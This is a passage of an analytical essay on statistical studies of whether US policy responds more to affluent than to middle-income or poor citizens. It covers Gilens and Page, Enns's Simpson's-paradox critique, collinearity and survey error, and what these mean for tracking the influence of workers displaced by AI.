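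Elkjær and Klitgaard suspect a cause common to all these countries, and their leading candidate is differences in how well informed people are. Better-informed people, who tend to be richer, may adjust their opinions faster to circumstances and to what governments can realistically do. Their views would then match the next change in policy even if governments gave those views no extra weight. In support, Elkjær and Klitgaard cite work by Elkjær and Iversen on 21 democracies, in which short-term changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich while long-run levels followed those of the middle class. A study of displaced workers could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it measured short-term changes or long-run levels.

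### The 90th percentile and the very rich

Gilens and Page's results led journalists to ask whether the United States was an oligarchy. The "economic elites" in their data are people at the 90th percentile of income, such as the two Bakersfield schoolteachers mentioned earlier, on about $155,000 a year.

Gilens and Page used the views of people at the 90th income percentile, about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, as a stand-in for those of the wealthy. They defended this choice with a 2011 survey that asked 13 policy questions. The views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. Gilens and Page inferred that the wealthy differ from the middle in the same direction as the affluent, but by more. An imperfect stand-in would then make the influence of the wealthy look smaller than it is.

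The 0.91 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears that the top 10 percent can stand in for the very rich, partly because the top 2 percent are themselves a fifth of the top 10 percent. Someone in the top 2 percent is also usually a well-paid professional, not a billionaire. Support at the 90th and 50th percentiles has a correlation of 0.94, so by the same reasoning the 90th percentile would be an excellent stand-in for the middle class. Enns also cites research on political networks of the very rich, whose members can be expected to donate more in a year than an "affluent" family earns.

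Gilens and Page acknowledged that they could not tell whether they were detecting the influence of the top 1 percent, the top tenth of 1 percent or the merely affluent. In a later book they wrote that they suspected the influence belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires. They may be right, since rich donors have obvious ways to influence politicians, but the slope for the 90th percentile doesn't show whether they are.

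If the main winners from automation turn out to be the owners of a few AI companies, a regression on the opinions of people earning $155,000 would not capture those owners' preferences. A more practical way to include them is probably to record which proposals their companies lobby for and against, as Gilens and Page did with ten industries.

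## When groups want the same things

Critics of Gilens and Page suspect that the slope for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03 in the joint model because the regression couldn't separate the effects of average and affluent citizens' opinions.

### How correlation blurs a slope

Suppose that middle-income and affluent people supported each proposal at the same rate, and that the chance of adoption rose by 0.40 as support went from nobody to everybody. A regression that included both groups could attribute all of the 0.40 to the affluent, all of it to the middle or half to each, and every division would predict the outcomes equally well. Real groups never agree perfectly, so a regression does produce an answer, but that answer depends on the small differences between the groups' opinions.

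Statisticians measure the damage with the variance inflation factor. For two groups whose support correlates at r:

Variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

The factor is the variance of an estimated slope divided by what that variance would be if the groups' opinions were unrelated. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, is multiplied by the square root of the factor. The last column below applies this to a hypothetical standard error of 0.10.

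| Groups in Gilens's data | r | Variance inflation factor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated groups, for comparison | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10th and 90th percentiles, only where they differ by more than ten points | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 10th and 90th percentiles, all proposals | 0.84 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| 50th and 90th percentiles, all proposals | 0.94 | 8.6 | 0.29 |

With a standard error of 0.29, an estimated β of 0.30 is compatible with values from about −0.27 to 0.87. Gilens's 1,779 proposals provide roughly as much information about the separate slopes of the middle and the affluent as 207 proposals would if the two groups' opinions were unrelated.

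Dropping the proposals on which rich and poor agree would lose a little information, even though the 0.60 row has a lower factor. According to Enns, only 723 proposals have a gap as large as that row's. Dividing 723 by the row's factor gives the equivalent of about 460 proposals on which the two groups' opinions are unrelated, compared with about 520 for the full list.

Including more groups in a regression makes the collinearity worse. Support at the 10th and 50th income percentiles correlates at 0.93, and in a regression that includes all three income groups, the variance inflation factor for the middle group is roughly 20. A regression on displaced workers, other workers and the affluent could easily have the same problem.

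Correlation between two groups' preferences barely affects how precisely a regression estimates their combined effect. When the correlation is 0.94, the regression estimates the sum of the two slopes between five and six times as precisely as the difference. A researcher can therefore be fairly sure that policy follows something both groups want and still not know which group matters.

### Did correlation produce the near-zero slope?

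Correlation between predictors makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, as Gilens has argued in defence of his work. He and Page corrected their data for correlated measurement error, which is survey error that shifts the measured opinions of several groups in the same direction. The correction lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78, and so the variance inflation factor from 8.6 to 2.6. They then estimated slopes of 0.03 for average citizens and 0.76 for affluent citizens, each with a standard error of 0.08, which is small enough to tell the two apart.

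*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) cites critics who worry about correlation, including Omar Bashir, a Princeton political scientist. Bashir created artificial datasets with known slopes. He copied the 0.78 correlation and Gilens and Page's slopes for the affluent and for interest groups, but set the true slope for average citizens to about 0.4. In more than 20 percent of the datasets, a regression like Gilens and Page's still estimated that slope at 0.05 or less. This problem went away when he lowered the correlation.

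Gilens reran Bashir's code and found two faults. Bashir had calculated a continuous score for each proposal and then converted it to a yes or a no, which shrank the true slope from 0.41 to 0.30. He had also kept only the simulated datasets in which each group's slope, estimated separately, resembled the one in the real data, about 2,500 out of 50,000. In those datasets, the estimated slope for average citizens averaged 0.11, which helps explain why many of the estimates were close to zero. Without these two steps, fewer than 1 percent of the estimates were close to zero.

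Gilens has the stronger case. Bashir reasonably wanted artificial data that looked like the real data, but his filter selected datasets in which average citizens seemed to matter little, and he then counted how often that result appeared. Gilens's rerun is also flawed, because it leaves the outcomes as continuous scores when real proposals either pass or fail. But he also resampled the real data 2,000 times and got almost the same standard errors as before.

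Neither simulation tests the correction for survey error, since both take the correlation of 0.78 as given. Enns found in a 2026 article that the result depends heavily on how much correlated error a researcher assumes, and nobody knows the true amount. The near-zero slope is therefore probably not an artifact of correlated preferences, but it could be an artifact of the correction. Gilens and Page wrote on the political science site Good Authority in 2016 that none of the criticisms undermined their central claims, but that was ten years before Enns's article.

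Another of Bashir's findings is less disputed. Swapping the slopes of 0.03 and 0.76, so that average citizens get the larger one, barely reduces the number of policy changes the model predicts correctly. Average citizens would apparently have got much the same laws with either slope.

### The dispute over coincidental representation

Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, used this similarity to explain why middle-income voters don't throw out politicians who ignore them. He argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle. Other researchers had assumed that coincidental representation ends where two groups' support differs by more than ten points, as it does for the middle and the affluent on 18 percent of proposals. Enns found that even on these proposals, the two groups' support correlates at 0.68. He then imagined a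 Congress that responded to the middle as strongly as Gilens had estimated it responds to the affluent, and gave the affluent no weight. About 66 percent of the predicted chances of adoption under this Congress fell within the margin of error of the original predictions for the affluent.

The argument depends on how groups rank proposals. In one of Enns's invented examples, 72 percent of middle-income people want more money for schools and 52 percent want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 percent of the affluent. The groups are 12 points apart on each proposal, but both rank schools first. A Congress with time for only one bill would choose schools whichever group it followed. A Congress that passed everything with majority support would pass both bills if it followed the middle, but only the schools bill if it followed the affluent. Enns thinks ranking is the better guide because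 budgets and time are limited. Gilens's data give some support for this, since even the most popular proposals pass only about half the time.

In his reply, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) agreed that the two groups often want the same things, but repeated his and Page's point that ordinary citizens who win this way are "more or less coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". He also doubted that the overlap was large enough to keep the middle class satisfied, because the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured.

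Enns responded that this comparison used only 5.1 percent of the proposals, and that treating the groups equally would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. He had claimed only that the middle should be about as satisfied as the affluent, who might not be very satisfied either. He also applied the ranking argument to turnout. Americans who don't vote are 8 to 14 points more supportive of five redistributive policies than voters, but both groups rank the five in the same order, with a higher minimum wage first and making it easier to organise a union last. It is therefore unclear whether higher turnout would lead to different laws.

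Enns may well be right about outcomes and Gilens about causes. The cause matters more for displaced workers, because groups that want the same things now may not always do so. Twenty outcomes also matter if they are the important ones, and Gilens's examples were the minimum wage and trade policy, which both affect people whose jobs are at risk.

Strong partisans are an example of groups that agree less. In surveys from 1999 to 2002, the support of strong Democrats and strong Republicans correlated at only 0.43, and the two groups were more than ten points apart on 72 percent of proposals. Republicans held most of the power in Washington during these years and the next few. Enns estimated a slope of 0.79 for strong Republicans and 0.10 for strong Democrats, and the slope for Democrats was indistinguishable from zero. When he imagined a government that followed strong Democrats instead, 76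 percent of the predicted chances fell outside the margin of error, compared with about a third for the middle class. Displaced workers could resemble either the middle class or strong partisans, depending on how much losing their work changes what they want.

Geography can also make politicians' positions coincide with the views of richer voters. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, an exchange with Enns, Gelman (2026) recalled finding that the political differences between Republican and Democratic states match the views of upper-income voters much more closely than those of lower-income voters. Senators could therefore resemble their richer constituents, as they do in Bartels's study, without listening to them more. Gelman still thinks the rich have outsized influence, but not because of these regressions, which contain no data on the truly rich.

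### Who wins when majorities disagree

Branham and colleagues counted how often policy matched each group's preference instead of using regression. Majorities of the middle and the rich (the 50th and 90th percentiles) agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6 percent. On the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87, or 53 percent to 47, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Where the groups were at least ten points apart, the rich won 56 times out of 101.

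| Proposals on which majorities disagreed | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, rich against | 20 | 58 | 26% |
| Rich in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 | 37% |

The rich seem to have had more of an advantage than 53 to 47 implies, though Branham and colleagues call the result very nearly a coin flip. The middle opposed change more often than the rich did, and 67 of its 87 wins came from proposals that failed, so an even split isn't quite the right benchmark. If Congress had adopted both kinds of proposal at the same rate, about 32 percent, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. The evidence is still weak, since a gap like the one between the actual adoption rates, 26 and 37 percent, would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

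Some decisions also appear on the list more than once. Bashir found at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, each counted as a separate win for the wealthy. If most of them are among the 185, one trade deal accounts for much of the margin of 11.

Middle-income and rich people disagreed on only 35 proposals in 22 years in economic policy, the area that probably matters most to displaced workers. The rich got their way on 20 of them. Middle-income people favoured 19 of the 35 while the rich opposed them, and three of those 19 were adopted.

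Poor people's results look more like coincidental representation. Proposals passed 40 percent of the time when majorities of all three income groups favoured them, but only 19 percent of the time when the poor alone did, slightly less often than when no group did. The 19 percent figure is imprecise because it is based on only 70 proposals, but it is probably the closest available guide to how often displaced workers would get the policies they want without allies.

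### Two governments with the same record

Alder and Birch are invented countries whose governments each consider 100 proposals a year. In both countries, half of the proposals each have the support of 80 percent of displaced workers, and the other half each have the support of 20 percent. The chance of adoption is 0.10 + 0.40 × support, as in the first worked example, but Birch's government counts the support of displaced workers, while Alder's counts only the support of affluent people.

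At first, affluent people in both countries agree with displaced workers about everything. About 21 of the 50 popular proposals pass in each country and 41 of the 50 unpopular ones fail, so displaced workers get their way on 62 of 100 proposals. β for displaced workers is 0.40 in both countries. Nobody could tell from these records which government was responding to displaced workers.

In 2035, affluent people change sides on 40 of the proposals, 20 of each kind, perhaps because they have to pay for the benefits that displaced workers want. Nothing changes in Birch, but in Alder, congruence with displaced workers falls from 62 percent to about 52, and β falls from 0.40 to 0.08.

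An analyst tracking Alder would probably report that its government stopped responding in 2035. If the government had stopped listening to displaced workers in 2028, the warning would come seven years late. If it had never listened to them, they would have had no influence to lose in 2035. The figures would be the same in both cases. The "always low" row of the earlier table would not help either, because Alder's β was high until the affluent changed their minds.

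Congruence can also fall in Birch. Suppose displaced workers there come to want more change and favour 80 of the 100 proposals instead of 50. They get 34 of the 80, and 16 of the 20 they oppose fail. Congruence drops to 50 percent, lower than in Alder, although the government gives their opinions as much weight as before. β stays at 0.40, but it would detect a government that had stopped responding to them in 2028 just as late as congruence would.

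Real groups don't agree about everything, but Enns found much the same problem in simulations that used the correlations in Gilens's data. After adjusting for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern holds within each part of the data but vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined, he estimated a separate slope for each income group. When the simulated government followed only the 90th percentile, the typical slope was 0.32 for the 90th percentile and 0.31 for the 10th, which it ignored. When it followed only the 10th percentile, both slopes were 0.31.

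Researchers can tell which group a government follows only from proposals on which the groups disagree. In Gilens's data, majorities of middle-income and rich people disagreed on about eight proposals a year, and fewer than two of those were economic.

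## Comparing only the policies on which groups disagree

Because income groups often agree, Gilens kept only the proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. This left 723 of the 1,779 proposals for comparing the 10th income percentile with the 90th, and 322 for comparing the 50th with the 90th.

Among the 723 policies, the logistic regression slope was 0.02 for the 10th percentile and 0.46 for the 90th, compared with 0.31 and 0.49 for the full list. A rise in support from 20 to 80 percent went with a roughly 3.6-fold increase in the odds of adoption at the 90th percentile, but only a 6 percent increase at the 10th. The middle did no better than the poor, with a slope of −0.01 against 0.47 for the affluent. Gilens (2005), in *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness*, had already concluded that policy is "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low-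 and middle-income citizens" when their views differ from those of the affluent.

By Enns's count, more than 8,250 academic publications have cited this body of work. Other researchers have applied the ten-point cut to other countries and to women. In May 2026, Enns argued that the cut itself had produced the near-zero slopes.

### How the cut flattens one slope and steepens the other

Here, a proposal is "affluent-leaning" if support for it is more than ten points higher at the 90th income percentile than at the 10th, and "poor-leaning" if support is more than ten points higher at the 10th. Gilens's 723 proposals are a mixture of the two.

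Poor people's support can't reach 90 percent for an affluent-leaning proposal, because affluent support would then have to exceed 100 percent. Poor people's support also can't fall below 10 percent for a poor-leaning proposal. Few proposals are near these limits, but selecting proposals by the gap between the groups shifts support for the others in the same direction. Poor people's support therefore tends to be lower for affluent-leaning proposals than for poor-leaning ones, while affluent people's support tends to be higher. Enns also found that affluent-leaning proposals were more numerous and, at any given level of support, more likely to become law.

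An example with six invented proposals shows how this distorts a slope. Proposals favored more by affluent people have a baseline 35 percent chance of adoption, and those favored more by poor people have a baseline 5 percent chance, perhaps because lobbyists prefer the former. For both kinds, the chance rises by 40 percentage points as support among poor people goes from 0 to 100 percent.

| Invented proposal | Poor people in favour | Affluent people in favour | Chance of adoption |
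|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent-leaning A | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| Affluent-leaning B | 40% | 60% | 51% |
| Affluent-leaning C | 60% | 80% | 59% |
| Poor-leaning D | 40% | 20% | 21% |
| Poor-leaning E | 60% | 40% | 29% |
| Poor-leaning F | 80% | 60% | 37% |

The slope is 0.40 for both groups within A, B and C, and also within D, E and F. But a single line through all six has a slope of −0.01 for the poor and 0.59 for the affluent. The proposals that poor people like best are mostly poor-leaning, and their low starting point cancels out the effect of extra support. The proposals that affluent people like best are mostly affluent-leaning, and their high starting point adds to the effect of support, making the line about one and a half times as steep as it should be.

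This is Simpson's paradox, and Enns found it in research on women too. Two studies that applied a gap cut to versions of Gilens's data, by Kopkin and Roberts and by Mathisen, found that policy had no relationship with women's preferences or even a negative one. In Mathisen's data, the most popular proposal among those that men liked better by more than ten points had the support of 71 percent of women. Among those that women liked better, the maximum was 94 percent. Proposals that men liked better also passed more often. Once Enns allowed for that difference, the slope for women rose from 0.02 to 0.52 in Kopkin and Roberts's data, and from −0.22 to 0.38 in Mathisen's. (The two pairs are on different scales.)

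### Three tests of the explanation

A pattern that could produce Gilens's result didn't necessarily produce it, so Enns tested the explanation in three ways.

He first simulated 1,000 datasets in which poor and affluent people had equal influence. The two groups' opinions had the same averages, ranges and correlation as in Gilens's data. The chance of adoption depended equally on both groups, with a slope of 0.164 each, and was higher for proposals that the affluent liked better, as in the real data. He then applied Gilens's ten-point cut. The typical estimate was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. These estimates are almost exactly what Gilens had found, but the one for the affluent is about three times the true figure.

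Next he balanced the real proposals by matching each affluent-leaning one with a poor-leaning one that had about the same level of support. He dropped proposals without a match, which removed nearly everything below 20 or above 80 percent support. The matching is partly random, so he repeated it 1,000 times. The remaining proposals still had gaps of more than ten points, and the two groups' opinions were as correlated as before. But the slope was now 0.44 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

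Finally, he kept all 723 proposals and added a group intercept to the regression, a variable equal to 1 for affluent-leaning proposals and 0 for poor-leaning ones. It accounts for the difference in their average chance of adoption, so β measures only how adoption changes as support rises among proposals of the same kind. The slopes were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

| Data and method | Slope, 10th percentile | Slope, 90th percentile |
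|---|---|---|
| Real data, ten-point cut only | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Simulated data, equal influence (0.164 each), ten-point cut only | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Real data, cut and balanced | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Real data, cut with group intercept | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The results for the middle class are less clear. Balancing raised the slope for the 50th percentile from −0.01 to 0.66, but used only 166 proposals. With a group intercept, the slope rose only to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

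To make his simulated data resemble the real data, Enns had to give proposals that the affluent liked better a higher chance of adoption. The simulation shows that equal slopes plus this head start would reproduce Gilens's numbers, but the head start could itself be partly due to affluent people's influence.

Still, the tests make it very hard to defend the slope of 0.02 as a measure of how much the poor matter. The paradox could also raise a false alarm about displaced workers. Suppose that lobbyists favour half of all proposals, and that these start with a 35 percent chance of adoption while the rest start with 5 percent. At first, workers' support is 30, 50 and 70 percent for the proposals in each half, and the government gives that support a weight of 0.40. After the workers lose their jobs, their support falls by ten points for the lobbyists' proposals and rises by ten points for the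 others. It now exactly matches that of the poor in the table of invented proposals, and their measured slope falls from 0.40 to −0.01, even though the government gives their support the same weight as before. An analyst who knew to record which proposals the lobbyists favour could correct for this.

### After the repair, everybody looks influential

In the article, Enns rejects the natural reading of 0.33 and 0.31 as evidence that Congress responds equally to rich and poor. Strength In Numbers, a polling podcast that interviewed Enns, came close to that reading in its summary, which describes the paradox as having obscured responsiveness to the poor. Enns's reasons for rejecting it matter as much as the criticism of Gilens.

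His simulations from the previous section of governments that follow only one income group show why. The table compares them with the simulation of equal influence under each of his two repairs.

| Group the simulated government follows | True slopes (10th, 90th) | Estimates after balancing | Estimates with group intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 0.164, 0.164 | 0.30, 0.34 | 0.32, 0.31 |
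| Affluent only | 0, 0.33 | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.31, 0.33 |
| Poor only | 0.33, 0 | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.33, 0.29 |

The estimates are nearly the same for all three governments, even though the governments are very different. A group with no influence gets an estimated slope of about 0.3. Even in the row where both groups matter, the estimates are nearly twice the true slopes, because each regression includes only one group and its slope also picks up the other group's influence.

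The invented proposals help explain why. Affluent support is always 20 points above poor support among A, B and C, so the two groups' opinions are perfectly correlated across those three. The same is true of D, E and F. Real gaps vary more, but both repairs compare affluent-leaning proposals with one another and poor-leaning proposals with one another, and within each set the groups' opinions are again nearly interchangeable. The correlation of 0.60 among the 723 proposals is lower than the 0.84 in the full list largely because the 723 mix the two sets. Comparing only within sets therefore removes most of what distinguishes the opinions of the poor from those of the affluent.

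Researchers can therefore miss real influence with Gilens's method and find influence that doesn't exist with the repaired one. They can't check which method gives the right answer without already knowing whom Congress follows. Enns concludes that the data don't show whether policy responds to these income groups, and he extends this conclusion to men and women and to supporters of the two parties.

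For anyone hoping to track displaced workers, this conclusion is more damaging than a finding that Gilens was wrong. If he had only chosen a faulty method, a better one might recover the answer from the same kind of data, but the 1,779 proposals may not contain the answer. A tracker that used Enns's repairs would avoid the false alarm described above, but, like the analyst watching Alder, it could still report a healthy β for workers who had no influence.

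### Entering the gap as a variable

Some researchers keep all the proposals and put the gap itself into the regression. This is appealing because the gap between two groups' support is much less correlated with either group's support than the groups are with each other. For the 10th and 90th percentiles, the equation is:

Policy = α + β × (P90 − P10) + error

Here, P90 and P10 are support at the two percentiles. Multiplying out the bracket gives:

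Policy = α + β × P90 − β × P10 + error

The equation forces the two slopes to be equal in size and opposite in sign. If β is positive, the model implies that policy follows the affluent and moves against the poor by the same amount, regardless of the data. In Gilens's data β is 2.70. A regression that includes both groups gives the same slopes, 2.70 for the affluent and −2.70 for the poor, if the researcher imposes that restriction, so the estimate is weaker evidence of inequality than it looks.

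The algebra also shows that when the groups have equal influence, β is proportional to the variance of P90 minus the variance of P10. Its sign then depends on which group's support varies more from proposal to proposal, not on whom the government follows. In Enns's simulations of equal influence, where the true slope was 2.43 for each group, the coefficient on the gap averaged −0.94. It was statistically significant in 31 percent of the datasets, whereas a sound test would give a false positive in about 5 percent.

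Bartels recommended a subtler version in 2023, which includes one group's support alongside the gap. With the middle class as the base, this is:

Policy = α + γ × P50 + β × (P90 − P50) + error

Rearranging it gives:

Policy = α + (γ − β) × P50 + β × P90 + error

This is the ordinary joint model with its terms regrouped, so it adds no information about who has influence. Enns estimates γ at 2.40 and β at 5.17, which makes the slope for the middle γ − β, or −2.77. That implies that, at a given level of affluent support, Congress is less likely to adopt a policy the more the middle class supports it, a result Gilens himself has called implausible. A reader could easily misread the two positive estimates as showing that policy responds to the middle and responds more to the affluent.

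### The public beside business

Since the income groups are so hard to separate, Enns suggests that these data may allow at most a study of the public as a whole. The public is easy to separate from organised interests, because its support for policies has a correlation of −0.07 with the positions of business groups and 0.13 with those of mass-membership groups such as unions and the AARP, the pensioners' lobby.

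In a regression on all 1,779 proposals, the slope was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for membership groups. Each variable runs from 0 to 1, so the odds of adoption are about 22 times as high for the most popular proposal as for the least popular, with the groups' positions held constant. The corresponding figures are about 11 for business groups and 3 for membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups is within the margin of error. When Enns corrected for random error in the measures, the public's slope was almost twice that of business groups.

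This rules out, or makes very unlikely, a Congress that responds only to lobbyists. Congress could still be following the affluent, because the general public's support correlates at 0.95 with support at the 90th income percentile. A government that listened only to people with incomes of $155,000 a year would therefore still appear to respond to the public. Enns says nobody can know whether government works this way, though he thinks the simple result, that public opinion and interest groups both matter, may be right.

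Slopes estimated for the whole public are of little use for displaced workers, who could be only a few percent of the public and could lose all their influence without noticeably changing the slope.

### Is the group intercept an advantage for the affluent?

After the repair the slopes are equal, so the only part of Gilens's inequality that remains is the group intercept, which is large. Enns's estimates imply that a proposal supported by half of poor people has about a 45 percent chance of adoption if it is affluent-leaning and 20 percent if it is poor-leaning. For a proposal supported by half of affluent people, the chances are about 38 and 24 percent, respectively.

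The political scientist Robert Erikson noticed this pattern well before Enns did. In *Income Inequality and Policy Responsiveness* (2015), he suggested that the proposals poorer people prefer may be harder to pass because they "face a more challenging political environment", not because politicians choose to ignore poorer people. Enns says this environment might include organised interests, the very rich, politicians' own preferences, and rules that make any change difficult. In a comment on the journal's page for Enns's article, the political theorist Terry Bouricius stressed politicians' preferences, suggesting that legislators may vote as the well-off would like simply because almost all legislators belong to the richest tenth of the population.

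The estimates give Erikson some support. If Congress followed only affluent opinion, then among proposals with equal affluent support, the number of poor people in favour would make no difference, and the group intercept in the regression for the 90th percentile should be about zero. Instead, it doubles the odds of adoption. Either Congress deliberately goes against the poor, which hardly anyone believes, or something else favours the proposals that poor people like less. Survey error could also contribute. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with regressions alone. The chances in the table of invented proposals fit a government that responds to both groups' support and to lobbyists, but they fit a government with a slope of 0.75 for the affluent and −0.35 for the poor exactly as well.

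Enns doubts that the group intercept is an advantage for the affluent. He gives the example of a 1986 proposal to cut Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, by $700 million. It was affluent-leaning, because 17 percent of affluent people and only 6 percent of poor people supported it. That gave it a better chance of passing than a 1989 proposal to increase the defence budget, which 17 percent of affluent people and 30 percent of poor people supported. It is odd to call this an advantage for the affluent when 83 percent of them didn't want Medicare cut. Ending the tax penalty on married couples and helping poorer students pay for college each had the support of 81 percent of affluent people. College aid was poor-leaning, because 94 percent of poor people supported it, so it had the lower chance of passing, which didn't help the affluent people who wanted it.

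Enns's eight examples are good, but in all of them majorities of rich and poor were on the same side. Whether the affluent have an advantage depends mostly on what happens when the two are on opposite sides, and in those cases a head start for affluent-leaning proposals plainly helps the affluent. The count by Branham and colleagues is weak evidence of an advantage for the rich, since proposals that only the rich majority favoured passed somewhat more often than those that only the middle favoured. The essay *No, capitalist liberal democracies* treats their 53 to 47 split between rich and middle as a cleaner test than regression. Counting wins avoids Simpson's paradox because it involves no slope, but 185 proposals are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

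In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusions change much. He said that if proposals do better when the affluent like them more than others do, that sounds close to what people took Gilens to be saying. He also suspected that most readers had always understood "politicians listen to rich people, not you" as a relative claim. Enns replied that much of the press coverage took the claim of no influence literally, and that believing it could put people off politics. He also thinks something other than responsiveness must explain the group intercept, because legislators don't have data on the gap between two groups' support for a bill and would hardly act on it if they did.

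Gelman seems right about the broad picture and Enns about the mechanism, which matters a good deal for displaced workers. AI companies might lobby harder each year against the proposals those workers prefer, lowering the proposals' baseline chance of passing, while Congress keeps giving the workers' support the same weight. The repaired β would then hold steady while the workers got less and less of what they wanted, and anyone who reported β without the group intercept would miss the decline.

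Gilens, Page and Bartels do not appear to have published a reply to the article. In early November 2026 the journal's page showed two reactions, one from Bouricius and one from Enns himself. Enns thanks Gilens for comments on the work, so Gilens saw it beforehand. Gilens could reply that his joint model finds the same inequality in the full list of proposals, without any ten-point cut, though that result depends on the disputed correction for survey error.

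## Errors in measuring what a small group wants

Gilens's joint model depends on a correction for survey error, which would be an even greater concern for anyone tracking displaced workers. Sampling error arises because a poll interviews only a few members of a group. Other errors differ between groups, for instance when people who rarely follow politics give less settled answers than people who do. Correlated measurement error, which Gilens and Page tried to correct, can come from a loaded question or a scandal in the week of the poll. Interviewing more people reduces only sampling error.

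### Twenty people in a thousand

Suppose that 2 percent of adults are displaced workers, leaving aside the harder matter of who belongs in the group. A poll of 1,000 adults then reaches about 20 of them. The usual margin of error, which should cover the true figure 19 times in 20, is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a poll interviews 20 displaced workers and ten favour a retraining law, the margin of error is 22 points, so the true share in favour could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent. A second poll of the same size a year later would have to show a change of about 31 points before anyone could be confident that opinion had moved. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 384 displaced workers, and finding that many takes a poll of about 19,000 adults.

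Preferences are easier to estimate for income groups than for displaced workers. People at the 14th income percentile are a reasonable guide to those at the 10th, so Gilens could use everybody's answers to fit curves relating preferences to income. In his simulations, Enns treats each of Gilens's estimates as about as precise as 100 interviews, which means a margin of error of about 10 points. Displaced workers aren't a point on a scale like income, so researchers can't fit such a curve for them.

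These errors flatten the slope however long the list of proposals is. The slope compares proposals that the workers seem to like with proposals they seem to dislike, and with 20 respondents, chance puts some proposals in the wrong category.

### How noise can invent inequality

Measurement error does much more damage when a regression includes two groups that usually agree. Suppose a government gives displaced workers and everyone else exactly equal influence, and the two groups' true support for proposals correlates at 0.94, like that of the middle and the affluent in Gilens's data. The polls measure everyone else's support perfectly, which is nearly true with 980 respondents, but they measure displaced workers' support with a reliability of 0.76, meaning that 76 percent of the variation in the workers' measured support is real and the rest is noise. A sample of 20 displaced workers gives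 about that reliability if their true support averages 50 percent across proposals, with a standard deviation of about 18 points.

A joint regression estimates the workers' slope from the part of their measured opinion that everyone else's opinion can't predict. If the true variance of each group's support is 1, that part contains 1 − 0.94² = 0.116 of real variation. It also contains all of the noise, which is 1/0.76 − 1 = 0.316. Only the real variation has anything to do with policy, so:

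Workers' estimated slope ÷ true slope = 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.316) = 0.27

Most of the missing influence turns up in the other group's slope, because everyone else's opinion is such a good stand-in for the workers':

Everyone else's estimated slope ÷ true slope = 1 + 0.94 × (1 − 0.27) = 1.69

Errors in measuring what displaced workers want can make everyone else appear to have more than six times as much influence as they do, even in a country where the two groups have equal influence. Studying ten times as many proposals would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Larger polls reduce the error, but slowly.

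| Displaced workers interviewed | Adults polled | Reliability | Workers' slope, as a multiple of the truth | Everyone else's slope, as a multiple of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 384 | 19,200 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The table also implies that the measured slope can rise over time while policy becomes less responsive to displaced people. If automation displaced 10 percent of adults instead of 2, an ordinary poll of 1,000 would reach 100 of them, and their measured slope would rise from 0.27 to 0.65 of its true value. Even if the government halved the weight it gave them over the same period, the measured slope would still go up.

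The problem shrinks if the groups disagree more. With a correlation of 0.43, the figure for strong Democrats and strong Republicans, 20 respondents would give multiples of 0.72 and 1.12. A regression on the workers alone is also less distorted, since noise reduces its slope by only 24 percent, but that slope includes everyone else's influence.

*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, by Elkjær and Klitgaard, summarises a version of this problem that James Stimson described in 2011. Better-off people tend to know more about politics, so polls probably measure their opinions with less error. When groups' opinions are also highly correlated, the regression gives the most weight to the opinions measured with the least error, even if politicians respond equally to everyone.

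In the invented example, suppose that three in ten displaced workers answer at random because they have never heard of the policy in question, such as wage insurance. Their measured support then moves towards 50 percent, the reliability falls to 0.59, and the multiples become 0.20 and 1.81. It is unclear whether displaced workers would be less informed. A laid-off actuary probably wouldn't be, and people tend to know about the policies that affect them.

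### What happened when the Senate samples grew

A reliability of 0.76 is better than what Bartels had for his study of senators. Bhatti and Erikson (2008), in *How Poorly are the Poor Represented in the US Senate?*, calculated that his survey had on average 48 low-income, 68 middle-income and 54 high-income respondents per state who gave a usable answer. They estimated reliability like this:

Reliability = (total variance − error variance) / total variance

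Total variance is how much a group's average opinion differed from state to state, and error variance is how much it would have differed through sampling alone. The share of total variance not explained by sampling error was 0.41 for the low-income group, 0.48 for the middle and 0.50 for the high, so at least half of the apparent differences between states were noise.

This doesn't mean noise fully explains Bartels's result. His measures of opinion were about equally unreliable for all three income groups. By the arithmetic above, if low- and high-income constituents had equal influence, these reliabilities would make the high-income slope about a third larger than the low-income one. He found a large slope for high-income constituents and a slope of roughly zero for low-income constituents.

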